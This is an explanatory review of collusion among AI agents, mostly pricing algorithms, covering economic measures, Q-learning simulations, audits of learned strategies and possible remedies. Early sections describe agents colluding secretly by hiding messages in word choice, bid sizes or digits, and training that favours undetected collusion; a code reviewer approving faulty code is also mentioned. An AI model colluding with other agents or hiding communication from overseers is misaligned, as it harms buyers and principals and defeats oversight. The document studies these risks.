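# Collusion among AI agents: how it arises, how it is detected, and whether mediating their communication reduces it

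## What collusion between AI agents is and how it is measured

Collusion among AI agents is coordination between two or more agents that benefits them, or increases the reward they pursue, while harming the person or organisation they work for, harming a third party, or breaking a rule they operate under. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and responds to the results. Some agents set prices for shops and petrol stations, some bid in auctions, and a growing number write software or inspect other agents' code. These jobs depend on the agents not colluding. Shoppers rely on sellers to undercut one another, and a company that has one agent review another's code relies on the reviewer to point out problems.

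Economists studied collusion among human firms long before there were AI agents, and both the standard measure of collusion and most of the vocabulary come from them. The measure compares what sellers earn with what they would earn if they competed and if they acted as a monopoly.

### A market with two sellers

Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each decides how much to produce, and the market price is 100 minus the total quantity. Each unit costs 10 to make. Economists call this quantity competition, or Cournot competition. If the firms compete only once and one produces 30 units, the other earns the most by also producing 30. Neither gains by changing its quantity alone, so these choices are an equilibrium of the one-shot game. The price is 40 and each firm earns 900.

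A single owner of both firms would produce less, 45 units in total, and sell them at 55. This joint-monopoly outcome earns each firm 1,012.5. Both sellers prefer that to 900, but they cannot sustain it if they interact only once. If one seller produces its half share of 22.5 units, the other earns the most by producing 33.75. The price then falls to 43.75, and the seller that produced more earns 1,139.06 while the other earns about 759.

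When the cartel raises the price from 40 to 55, the two sellers together gain 225, while buyers lose 787.5 in consumer surplus. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay.

In price competition, or Bertrand competition, sellers set prices and buyers choose among them. With identical products, the sellers undercut each other until the price equals the cost of 10 and nobody makes a profit, which is the one-shot equilibrium. Experiments with pricing agents mostly use products that differ a little, so a seller that charges more loses only some of its customers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses such a market with four sellers, each with a unit cost of 1. Each seller earns 0.08 at the one-shot equilibrium price of 1.33 and 0.20 at the joint-monopoly price of 2.05. As in the Cournot market, each seller has an incentive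 to cheat. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05 raises its own profit to 0.34 and reduces each rival's to 0.08.

### Who is harmed, and whose objective the agents abandon

Most cooperation between AI agents is what their principals (the people or organisations on whose behalf they act) want. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the term AI collusion for cooperation that is unwanted, which is reasonable but leaves open who does not want it. Cases differ in who is harmed and whose objective the agents have abandoned. Two delivery agents that swap parcels so that both finish sooner harm nobody and still do what their principals asked. Two pricing agents that settle on a price of 55 also do what their principals asked, but they harm the buyers, who pay more. A reviewing agent that approves another agent's faulty code abandons its principal's objective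 and harms that principal.

The difference affects who will look for the problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that a company whose agents collude on prices typically benefits. The company therefore has little reason to investigate.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) defines collusion as a coordinated departure from prescribed rules or norms to gain an advantage at others' expense. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents, instead tests whether a coalition steers a system away from the objective its designer set. A definition based on rules alone would miss some harmful coordination. For example, a marketplace may have no rule against matching a rival's price, but customers still pay the higher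 price that results.

A definition based on harm closes that gap, but it needs a baseline to measure the harm against. Foxabbott and colleagues proposed such a definition in 2023, and *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) examines it at length. It requires a group of at least two colluders and a separate group of victims. One way of playing is weakly collusive relative to another if every colluder gains and every victim loses. It is strongly collusive if both ways of playing are also equilibria. If the buyers are treated as players, 22.5 units per seller is weakly collusive relative to 30. It becomes strongly collusive once the sellers are patient enough that neither wants to cheat.

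Rose and colleagues find this unworkable for language models, which may not have consistent preferences by which to measure gains. They also point to the 2026 incident in which agents being tested at OpenAI attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which harmed an outsider but left no agent in the group worse off. Under their own definition, an outside party decides which actions are harmful, and a group colludes when its members take a harmful action after communicating, either directly or by watching one another's past actions. This definition works well for a break-in but less well for prices, because the outside party would have to choose the price between 40 and 55 at which harm begins.

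The colluders' gain and the victims' loss can also differ in size. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) analyses a game called Cleanup, in which agents collect apples and can freeze their neighbours for a few steps. Two colluding agents spare each other and target the same victim. Most of the harm comes from suppressing the victims, and the colluders' own gain is smaller. An auditor who looked only for suspiciously successful agents could miss this collusion.

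### Tacit, explicit and secret collusion

In explicit collusion, the agents reach an agreement through messages. For example, one seller proposes that each produce 22.5 units, and the other accepts. In tacit collusion, the sellers coordinate without proposing anything. One cuts its output and the other follows, and if either raises its output, the other does the same. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes tacit collusion as the ability of a group of sellers to coordinate on higher prices or profits, at consumers' expense, even without an explicit agreement.

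In secret collusion, agents hide their communication inside something that looks innocent. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) focuses on steganography, which conceals one message within another so that readers do not notice it. Agents can hide a message in their choice of words or topic, and Reid and colleagues also list the size and timing of bids. A seller that produced 22.51 units one day and 22.53 the next could be passing numbers to its rival in the last digit. Tacit and explicit collusion are then hard to tell apart, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns they will be when agents communicate in ways very different from humans.

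Competition law generally requires an agreement, so tacit collusion among human firms is often lawful. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that this tolerance rests on the factual assumption that tacit collusion is difficult, unstable and error-prone when firms act independently, and that this assumption does not hold for AI agents. The legal argument therefore depends on evidence from experiments and market data about how AI agents behave.

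None of these forms requires intent. Motwani and colleagues show why with a small model. Split an agent's objective into a goal, such as profit, and conditions on how the agent reaches it, enforced by a penalty if someone catches it breaking them. Colluding openly and colluding secretly serve the goal equally well, and only open collusion draws the penalty. Secret collusion then scores higher than honest play. Put a fine of 200 per round on detected collusion in the Cournot market: competition earns 900, open collusion 812.5, undetected collusion 1,012.5. Any procedure that strengthens whatever scores well will push toward the last of these, with no plan to deceive anyone. (The fine has to exceed the gain of 112.5 for open collusion to come out worst. With a fine of 50 it still beats competing, a condition that the model leaves unstated.)

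Leaving intent out is also practical, because a simple trading program has no mental state that a court or an auditor could examine, and buyers who pay 55 are equally worse off whatever the reason for the price.

### When a cartel holds

The cheat's profit of 1,139.06 comes from a single round, but sellers in real markets compete again the next day. A *repeated game* models this by having the same players face the same choices round after round, with each able to base its behaviour on what happened before. The prospect of future profit can then deter a seller from cheating today.

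How well collusion holds depends on the discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1 and reflects both impatience and the chance that the market will end before then. The simplest way to enforce collusion is the grim trigger strategy, in which each member of the cartel produces the collusive quantity as long as everyone else does, and returns permanently to the one-shot equilibrium after anyone cheats.

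A seller that stays loyal earns the collusive profit in every round, which is worth

collusive profit / (1 − δ).

A seller that cheats takes the deviation profit once and the punishment profit from then on, worth

deviation profit + δ × punishment profit / (1 − δ).

Loyalty pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second, and rearranging gives the condition

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − punishment profit).

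In the example, the threshold for δ is (1,139.06 − 1,012.5) / (1,139.06 − 900), or about 0.53. A seller who cheats gains 126.56 now but gives up 112.5 in every later round, which is attractive only to a seller who cares very little about the future. At δ = 0.5, cheating is worth slightly more than colluding (2,039 against 2,025), but at δ = 0.9 it is worth less (9,239 against 10,125).

A cartel is harder to sustain with more sellers, because each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by breaking the agreement. In the same market, the threshold discount factor rises to 0.61 with four sellers and 0.75 with ten. The threshold in Lee's four-seller price market is similar, at about 0.56. Software can easily exceed these thresholds, since a seller that discounts at 5 per cent a year and resets its quantity every day has a discount factor of about 0.9999 per round.

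So impatience will rarely stop pricing software from colluding. The calculation also assumes other conditions that are harder to meet. Sellers must be able to see when another has cheated, and no new seller may enter and undercut the cartel. Idowu and colleagues list both among the circumstances in which collusion is stable. The sellers must also not know which round is the last. If they do, cheating in that round can't be punished later, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Experimenters who want to leave room for collusion, such as Lee, therefore tell their agents that the game will last an unknown number of rounds.

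### What the folk theorem leaves open

The grim trigger is one of many possible strategies, and the folk theorem gives the general result. In an infinitely repeated game with patient enough players, almost any achievable combination of average profits can arise in some equilibrium, as long as each player earns more than the lowest profit its rivals can hold it to. In the Cournot market that minimum is zero, because a rival can drive the price down to cost by producing 90 units. The two sellers could therefore earn 1,012.5 each in equilibrium, 990 each, or 1,300 and 700. They could also earn the competitive 900 each, or 500 each, which is worse for both than competition.

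The theorem shows that collusion can be stable once the sellers are playing the right strategies. It gives no reason to think that two programs that start out ignorant and adjust as they go will find those strategies, or settle into any equilibrium at all. It is therefore not a prediction that patient algorithms will collude, though people sometimes take it as one.

Filling that gap requires a theory of how the particular agents learn. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) gives one for a specific family of learners. Each seller holds a belief about how its rivals behave and plays a slightly randomised best response to it. The seller occasionally tests the belief against what it has observed and draws a new one if the belief fails. It sometimes replaces a belief that passes, too, but less often the more profit it expects under that belief. A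 seller that is doing badly is therefore the most likely to disrupt the current arrangement, so the arrangements that last are those in which the worst-off seller does as well as possible.

When patient sellers with long enough memories and accurate enough observation use the rule in Cournot competition, even the lowest-earning seller makes more than its one-shot profit. If the sellers are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable" under these conditions, even though nobody has told the sellers to maximise joint profit. But the result depends heavily on its conditions. It describes the limit in which experimentation and testing errors shrink towards zero, and it requires sellers to know enough about their own payoffs to calculate a best response. It proves that ordinary-looking learning rules can select collusion, but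 a different rule could select another outcome.

### The profit gain index

To compare markets with different costs and demand, researchers convert profit to a common scale. Most take their measure from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, the study of self-taught pricing programs that set off much of this research:

profit gain index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

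The competitive profit is what sellers earn in the one-shot equilibrium. If two Cournot sellers earn 990 each, each earns 90 more than the competitive profit of 900. Under monopoly each would earn 112.5 more, so their index is 90/112.5, or 0.8. Buyers can pay more than cost even when the index is 0. In this market, they would pay 40 for a product that costs 10 to make.

The index is convenient, but the same value can correspond to different losses for buyers. The sellers can each earn a profit of 990 at a price of 48.29, below the monopoly price, or at 61.71, well above it. The index is 0.8 in both cases, but compared with competition, buyers lose about 463 at the lower price and about 1,067 at the higher one. If prices rise far enough above the monopoly level, so many customers leave that profit drops below the competitive level and the index turns negative, as it also does in a price war.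 In Lee's experiment, the markets run by GPT models captured none of the monopoly rent, even though their prices had drifted above the monopoly level.

One remedy is to report prices as well. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calculates the index from prices instead of profits, with the same two benchmarks. The two cases above score 0.55 and 1.45 on this price index. The lower score is well below the profit index of 0.8 because profit climbs steeply when prices first rise above the competitive level and flattens out near the monopoly price. Sellers can therefore get most of the profit gain from a cartel with about half of the price rise.

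Averaging over sellers also hides how unevenly they share the gain. A pair that earns 1,080 and 900 has the same average index as a pair that earns 990 each, though the seller earning 900 has gained nothing. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) therefore replaces the simple average with one that drops when a single seller takes most of the gain, and Wang and Wu use the profit of the worst-off firm.

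However it is calculated, the index measures an outcome. Two badly designed programs that got stuck at 25.85 units each, and would not react if the other produced more, would also score 0.8. To distinguish them from a cartel, researchers have to see what happens after one of them cheats. Calvano and colleagues found that their programs punished cheating for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices, which is much better evidence of collusion than the level of profit. Where agents do not sell anything and no monopoly benchmark exists, some researchers use regret, the gap between the group's score on its stated objective and the best score it could have achieved.

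### Two kinds of agent

Nearly all the experimental evidence comes from two very different kinds of agent. A Q-learning agent uses a table that holds an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each situation it can recognise. After every round, it moves the entry for the action it just took part of the way toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. It occasionally tries an action at random. In the Cournot market, each seller chooses from fifteen quantities and a situation is defined by both sellers' previous choices, so the table covers 225 situations and has 3,375 entries. The agent starts with no information about demand or costs, or even that the other quantity belongs to a rival, and everything it learns about the market is stored in the table.

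A language-model agent is a large language model wrapped in software that lets it plan, act, observe the result and repeat. Motwani and colleagues distinguish what is in the agent's context, the text it can currently read, from what training has left in its parameters. The context can be small, as it is for Lee's sellers. Each seller has a fixed instruction to maximise long-run profit. It also receives the number of firms, the unit cost, the range of allowed prices and a table of the last twenty rounds. It can leave itself a plan and an insight of at most forty words each, but older records are not kept. It is not told the demand function, and the model's parameters do not change during play.

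The parameters' contribution is harder to establish, but it is present from the first move. In Lee's experiment, Gemini models opened at higher prices than the other three makers' models, before any seller had a history to go on. A language model's training text presumably includes accounts of price wars and cartels. Collusion among Q-learners must come from the rewards and the learning rule, but with language models it may also come from the training text or the wording of the instruction. Language models can also send messages, which makes explicit and secret collusion possible, while Q-learners in a pricing game can signal only through their prices or quantities.

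Q-learners and language models are also hard to inspect, for different reasons. A Q-learner's table shows how it will respond to any move by its rival, but contains no explanation for the response. Language models can produce long explanations of their prices, which may not match the computation that set those prices.

Three largely empirical questions remain. How does collusion arise among each kind of agent, with and without messages between them? How can an observer detect it from only the agents' prices, their conversation or the internals of their models? If every message must pass through a mediator that can block or rewrite it, does the risk of collusion fall, or do the agents coordinate through another channel?

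## Simulations of pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error

Q-learning agents are the simplest case for studying how collusion starts, because they begin with no knowledge of the market and cannot send messages. When economists have these agents compete in simulated markets, prices usually settle well above the competitive level. Researchers disagree about whether sellers keep prices high because undercutting brings retaliation or because they have never learned that undercutting is profitable. The two explanations call for different remedies, although buyers lose the same amount in both cases.

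### The learning rule

Write Q(s, a) for the long-run profit that a Q-learner's table assigns to action a in situation s. When the learner takes that action, earns a profit and arrives in situation s′, it changes that one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in situation s′)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, and both sellers have been charging 1.78 and earning 0.322 per period. Continuing forever is worth 0.322/0.05, or 6.44. The entry for undercutting in one seller's table is 6.48, so that seller tries a price of 1.58 and earns 0.353. Its rival will now charge less, and the best entry in the new situation is only 6.10. The entry for undercutting becomes 0.85 × 6.48 + 0.15 × (0.353 + 0.95 × 6.10), or 6.43, which is less than the value of staying at 1.78. The new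 entry reflects the profit lost to the rival's reaction, even though the algorithm has no model of a rival.

The learner gets no information about the other prices it could have charged, so its value estimates for those prices don't change. This makes Q-learning slow, and several critics attribute the high prices to it.

The learner has to try actions that look bad to fill in the table, so with probability ε it picks an action at random instead of the one with the highest entry. A single Q-learner in an unchanging environment will find the best policy under fairly mild conditions. When two sellers learn at once, each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing, so that guarantee no longer holds and researchers rely on simulation.

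### Two sellers and fifteen prices

In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues ran, two sellers offer slightly different products that each cost 1 to make. Buyers choose between the two products and buying nothing. Seller 1's sales at prices p₁ and p₂ are

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Economists call this logit demand. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing, and the 0.25 determines how sensitive buyers are to price (a smaller number makes them more likely to switch). The one-shot equilibrium price is 1.47, at which each seller earns 0.223. The joint-monopoly price is 1.93, at which each earns 0.338.

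The sellers choose simultaneously from fifteen equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, so they can price slightly below the competitive price or slightly above the monopoly price. Each seller's memory covers only the two prices of the previous period. At first they price entirely at random, and the probability ε of a random price then falls with time t as ε = e^(−βt). In the case that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, β is 0.000004, so a seller still picks about one price in seven at random after 500,000 periods. Random exploration alone visits each entry of the table about twenty times.

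A session ended when neither seller's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions reached that point, taking from 400,000 to several million periods. The simulations covered 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, with 1,000 sessions each, and the average profit gain index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across combinations. It was 0.85 in the case examined closely.

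The sellers coordinated in different ways. In 64 per cent of those sessions, both prices became constant, though often at different levels for the two sellers. In the rest, prices ended in repeating cycles, mostly of two periods.

Calvano and colleagues point out that Waltman and Kaymak had already found in 2008 that Q-learners reduced output, which raises profits. But the reduction was even larger when the learners had no memory and so could not punish rivals, which suggests poor learning rather than collusion. Calvano and colleagues ran the same check, and their sellers made only small gains without memory. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit index fell to 0.16, and the coarse price grid could account for about 0.12 of that. Their sellers therefore learn roughly to compete when competition is the only equilibrium.

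They then changed the market one feature at a time:

| Market | Profit gain index |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers (baseline) | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's unit cost cut from 1 to 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Demand shifts at random (largest shocks) | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |

Every change weakened the coordination without eliminating it. Entry and exit weakened it most. In those simulations, the sellers' punishments were mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases.

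### What happens after a forced price cut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues let a session settle and then forced one seller to cheat for a single period, usually by charging the price that earned it the most against the rival's current price. Both sellers then went back to following their tables.

When one seller cut its price, the rival cut its own in the next period. The rival's price fell by about 13 per cent, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Prices then rose again, usually returning to their earlier level within five to seven periods. The seller that cut first typically lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. The sellers never used the grim trigger, in which punishment is permanent. Calvano and colleagues think this is because sellers that experiment will sooner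 or later undercut by accident, and permanent punishment would then keep prices low.

Two further observations persuaded the researchers that this was punishment rather than a disturbed system returning to equilibrium. After a small price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again, which would be odd if the system were only returning to equilibrium. Harsher responses were also associated with higher profits across the learning settings (a correlation of 0.76).

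Other work confirms that a Q-table can hold a punishment rule. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, if the learned tables meet certain conditions, the sellers follow exactly a grim-trigger strategy from then on. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a Q-learner settled on a rule that punishes a deviation for one period and then forgives it.

### Sellers who move in turn, and faster learners

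Competing programs rarely update their prices at the same instant. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had two Q-learners take turns, so each could see its rival's price before setting its own. With only a few prices to choose from, the sellers often converged to collusive equilibria sustained by reward and punishment. With more prices, they increasingly fell into cycles, undercutting each other step by step until one raised its price sharply and the decline began again. Klein finds that these cycles are generally not equilibria, but that average prices still exceed the competitive level. *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* extends the model to uncertain market conditions. Moderate uncertainty allows both outcomes, but as uncertainty grows, only price wars occur.

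The other obvious weakness of the original experiment is that its algorithms learn slowly. With middling learning settings, they needed 850,000 periods, which would take 97 years if prices changed once an hour, as they do on average at German petrol stations. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, therefore replaced the table with neural networks, using a method called soft actor-critic. One network, the critic, estimates the value of a price in a given situation, and another, the actor, chooses prices. Each observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices, so the learner doesn't have to try every combination of price and situation. It experiments most where it is least certain.

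These sellers reached above-competitive prices in about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years of hourly pricing, but did so less reliably. The profit gain index averaged about 0.30 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.60, while sellers pricing uniformly at random would have scored 0.40. Frick repeated the forced price cut and found it unprofitable in 36 per cent of tests. In most of the others, the seller that cut its price gained almost nothing, typically hundredths of a per cent.

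The test behind the 36 per cent figure is informative only when prices are also high. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, the figure was 41 per cent, because there is little to gain from undercutting a rival whose prices are already low. High prices alone are not enough to show collusion either. Another modern method, proximal policy optimisation, passed an index of 0.80 in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices regardless of what its rival did, so a competent rival could have undercut it without retaliation.

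### Learned punishment or failed competition

Many critics suspect that the last case also occurs, less obviously, in the Q-learning simulations. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) reduced the problem to two prices, so that they could list every possible strategy and identify the ones that amount to reward and punishment. Their sellers did not systematically learn those strategies, and other strategies produced a substantial share of the high prices. They also showed that strategies with no collusive logic can produce the same drop and recovery after a forced cut, which would mean that this sequence cannot prove collusion.

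If the threat of retaliation does not explain the high prices, one possible explanation is that a Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied learners that also calculate what every other price would have earned in the same period, and den Boer and colleagues report that prices then fell to the competitive level. The simplest version of the result involves sellers that maximize only current profit, so threats could not affect their prices. High prices survive among these sellers because their estimates for low prices are out of date.

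Sellers' algorithms can also arrive at high prices because their learning is correlated, which Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. For example, suppose two sellers have no memory and can charge only a high or a low price. When both drift to the low price, both earn little and lower their estimates of its value at about the same time. Both then switch to the high price, which looks good to each because each has mostly tried it when the other was also charging it. A seller would earn more by undercutting, but its experience of the low price comes largely from periods when its rival was charging the low price too. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) note in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that this coupling can disappear under other learning rates. They also describe work by Hansen and colleagues in which two copies of a simple deterministic algorithm,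 facing demand without noise, become synchronized by the third round.

Collusion also depends on how much the sellers explore. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) simulated a price-setting duopoly under 1,600 combinations of exploration rates. Collusion was highest with moderate exploration and absent when only one seller explored. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a result that Q-learners that explore enough do not collude.

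High prices can also arise without threats when both firms price competently. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues model one firm as committing to an algorithm before the other firm chooses how to respond. The first firm may choose a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run does about as well as the best single fixed price would have done. As Baek and colleagues summarise the result, if the other firm then approximately optimises against that algorithm, prices end up above the competitive level.

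### The audit of frozen pricing rules

Most of these objections came from separate experiments with different set-ups. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested several of them on the same population of sellers. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the market of Calvano and colleagues for two million periods each. They then froze the sellers' tables and switched off exploration, so every measurement reflected what the sellers had already learned.

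The results matched the original findings. The index calculated from prices instead of profits was 0.67. If both sellers charge the same price, that corresponds to a profit gain of about 0.86, almost exactly the original result. After one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and prices recovered in 1,006.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then asked what else would make prices recover. With both tables frozen, the two previous prices determine the next two. Only 225 combinations of prices are possible, so any sequence must eventually settle at a fixed pair of prices or a repeating cycle, called an attractor. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of tables, all 225 combinations led to the same attractor, so prices would return to their usual pattern after any disturbance. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned 70 per cent of the time, but they took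 about fourteen periods, compared with five for the trained pairs.

The recovery of prices therefore does not identify the mechanism behind it, but it does not rule out punishment either. Calvano and colleagues had themselves reported that prices recovered from every situation in 92 per cent of sessions, and had read this as a sign that the sellers reliably restart cooperation. A well-designed cartel that forgives deviations would produce the same pattern. The audit shows that recovery alone is not enough to infer a cartel.

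The response to a forced price rise is harder to explain as punishment. When the experimenters raised one seller's price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own from about 1.78 to 1.51 in 960 pairs, as if the first seller had cheated. Epivent and Lambin had found this earlier. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concede, a punishment rule may in theory respond to any departure from the agreed price, including one that benefits the rival, but human cartels do not seem to work that way. If prices also fall sharply after a rise, the sharp fall after a small cut is weaker evidence of retaliation than it first appeared.

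The experimenters also had each trained seller face a scripted opponent that played the grim trigger, cooperating until it was undercut and then punishing permanently. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the sellers undercut it and set off the punishment. The test is a little harsh, since a seller that stores what it learns in a table may rarely have met the starting situation in training. Still, a seller that had learned in general that undercutting brings retaliation ought to have done better. The table could have held a working punishment rule, since the experimenters wrote some by hand that fitted into the same 3,375 entries.

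A one-period price cut followed by a return to the old rule was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, in line with what Calvano and colleagues had found. Deterrence was weaker when the cheating seller did not have to return to its old rule. The best possible plan against each frozen rival, taking account of the rival's reaction at every step, raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. The rival's table is close to untrained away from the usual prices, which presumably leaves many situations to exploit. Both sellers were playing an exact best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

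Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions reached an equilibrium, with an average loss of 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier calculation covered single departures from the usual path, after which the seller resumes its learned rule. If so, both figures can be right, because a seller loses money by departing once but makes some by departing for longer.

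These sellers trained for two million periods with regular resets, which differed from the original procedure, so they may have been less fully trained. Five pairs trained to the original stopping rule gave the same pattern, but the gain from the best plan shrank to 10.4 per cent. The sample is small, but the drop suggests that training time accounts for part of the gap. Training time may also explain a disagreement about finer price grids. With 100 prices, the audit found a price index of only 0.24, equivalent to a profit gain of about 0.37 when sellers charge equal prices. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 0.70 in sessions that ran until behaviour was stable.

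### Matching sellers with strangers

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether sellers' learned strategies for sustaining high prices would work against new opponents. They paired frozen sellers from separate training runs in 2,000 random matches. The price index fell by 80 per cent, from 0.669 to 0.134, and in 7.4 per cent of matches prices were below the competitive level. Matching sellers that had settled on the same price in their original pairs did not help, because they had learned different ways of returning to that price.

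Calvano and colleagues had also re-matched sellers, but left learning on. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose to somewhat below its original level as the new partners adapted, which took less than a tenth of the original training time. They described the coordination as almost completely specific to the pair. Freezing the tables, as in the other experiment, shows that a seller brings very little to a new market without further learning.

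The audit provides strong evidence that these Q-learners had not acquired a transferable skill of enforcing a cartel. It provides weaker evidence against any deterrence within a trained pair, since the simplest form of cheating did lose money there. The audit covers only table-based learners in one market, and Frick's neural networks may behave differently. In the run that Frick maps in detail, small price cuts led back to high prices, while larger ones led both sellers to a second resting point near the competitive price. However, Frick tested only one-period cuts and cuts repeated for five periods, not the most profitable way to cheat.

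### Sellers who ignore their rivals' prices

Much commercial pricing software uses a simpler method than reinforcement learning. It fits a demand curve to the firm's own past prices and sales, picks the price that maximises profit on that curve, and repeats as data come in. The curve often leaves out competitors' prices. Baek and colleagues studied what happens when every firm prices this way.

The error pushes prices up whenever rivals' prices move together. Suppose a seller's true sales are 2.5 − its own price + 0.4 × the rival's price, with no production cost. Suppose also that whenever its own price is 1 higher, the rival's tends to be r higher. Customers lost to the seller's own price rise are partly replaced by customers fleeing the rival's, so a regression that ignores the rival estimates the loss at 1 − 0.4r instead of 1. Demand looks less sensitive to price than it is. If both sellers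 make the same mistake, the price at which neither wants to move is

2.5 / (1.6 − 0.4r)

The price is 1.56 when r = 0, which is the competitive price, 1.79 when r = 0.5, and 2.08 when r = 1, which is the monopoly price. Neither firm retaliates or observes the other's price in any of these cases.

In the model of Baek and colleagues, prices can become correlated even though the firms act separately. The firms first post independent random prices and then start optimising. If their early prices happen to be similar, and all above or all below the competitive level, their first adjustments go in the same direction. This makes the prices in the data correlated, which biases the next estimate, and the process repeats. With two firms, at least a quarter of the possible pairs of average starting prices lead to this outcome. In the limiting case of identical averages and tiny random variation, firms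 that begin below the competitive price end up at the monopoly price. Simulations based on the Boston rental market produced high prices under a broad range of starting conditions.

In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) reach a less worrying conclusion. Their sellers keep adding random variation to their prices after the opening phase. If the variation persists, it breaks up the correlation, and even sellers who ignore their rivals arrive at competitive prices. If it fades too quickly, the outcome depends on chance. In simulations with identical settings, one pair of sellers ended close to the competitive price, another close to the monopoly price, and a third in between.

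Wu and Zeevi also find that a seller would not choose to ignore its rivals. A seller that includes competitors' prices in its demand model earns more than one that leaves them out, whether or not its rival does the same. If all sellers reason this way, they all use the correct model and prices become competitive. Among sellers that still leave out competitors' prices, the one that varies its own price most learns best, at the others' expense, which encourages all of them to experiment more.

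The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because they make different assumptions about experimentation. Which assumption holds in practice is an empirical question. Varying prices at random and collecting rivals' prices both cost money, so a firm could easily do too little of both. It may also not realize that its model is wrong, because the high prices look like good results.

### What would bring prices down

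If sellers have learned to punish each other, the problem is in each program. An authority could test a program for retaliation, as Calvano and colleagues propose, and order the firm to remove that behavior. Replacing one of the firms would achieve little, because the remaining seller would punish the newcomer in the same way.

If the coordination depends on a particular pair of programs, the advice is nearly the opposite, because there is no rule to remove. Disrupting the pair works, at least for a time. New entrants, rotation of software or forced retraining would all break the match between the programs' tables. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limit this claim to frozen programs. That limit is sensible because Calvano and colleagues' sellers coordinated again within tens of thousands of periods when they could keep learning. An authority would have to repeat the disruption, and buyers would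 pay high prices between disruptions.

There is only poor evidence that preventing programs from seeing rivals' prices reduces collusion. Hiding prices might help if collusion depends on the threat of punishment, because a seller cannot retaliate against a price cut it cannot observe. But the firms in Baek and colleagues' model see no rival prices and can still reach the monopoly level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also cite an experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which Q-learners that could react only to their own last price kept colluding with unfamiliar partners, and this restriction made their collusion more likely to survive a change of partner.

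When pricing algorithms fail to compete, the natural remedy is better learning, and firms have some reason to adopt it on their own. A program that checks what other prices would have earned, or models its rivals correctly, can take profit from one that doesn't. Den Boer and colleagues therefore see no immediate reason for alarm about Q-learning, although they support competition authorities' efforts to understand more capable algorithms. I am less confident than they are that firms will fix the problem themselves, because Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found that competent algorithms can still produce high prices.

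The legal consequences also differ. A program that demonstrably retaliates against price cuts looks something like a party to an agreement, but two programs that have merely failed to discover undercutting do not. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the lack of a punishment rule counts against treating such a pair as a cartel. A law against agreements would then not cover them, and a law against high prices would need a legal threshold for what is too high.

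### Identical sellers and very long training

Nearly all of these simulations give both sellers the same algorithm, start them at the same moment and never let either switch. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues object that real firms choose their software and would drop a program that a simple alternative could beat. They found such an alternative for Q-learning. Frick replies that we must know what happens after firms adopt learning algorithms before we can work out whether they would adopt them. This is fair, but it leaves the adoption decision unexplained. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, there is also no evidence that Q-learning is particularly widespread in commercial pricing.

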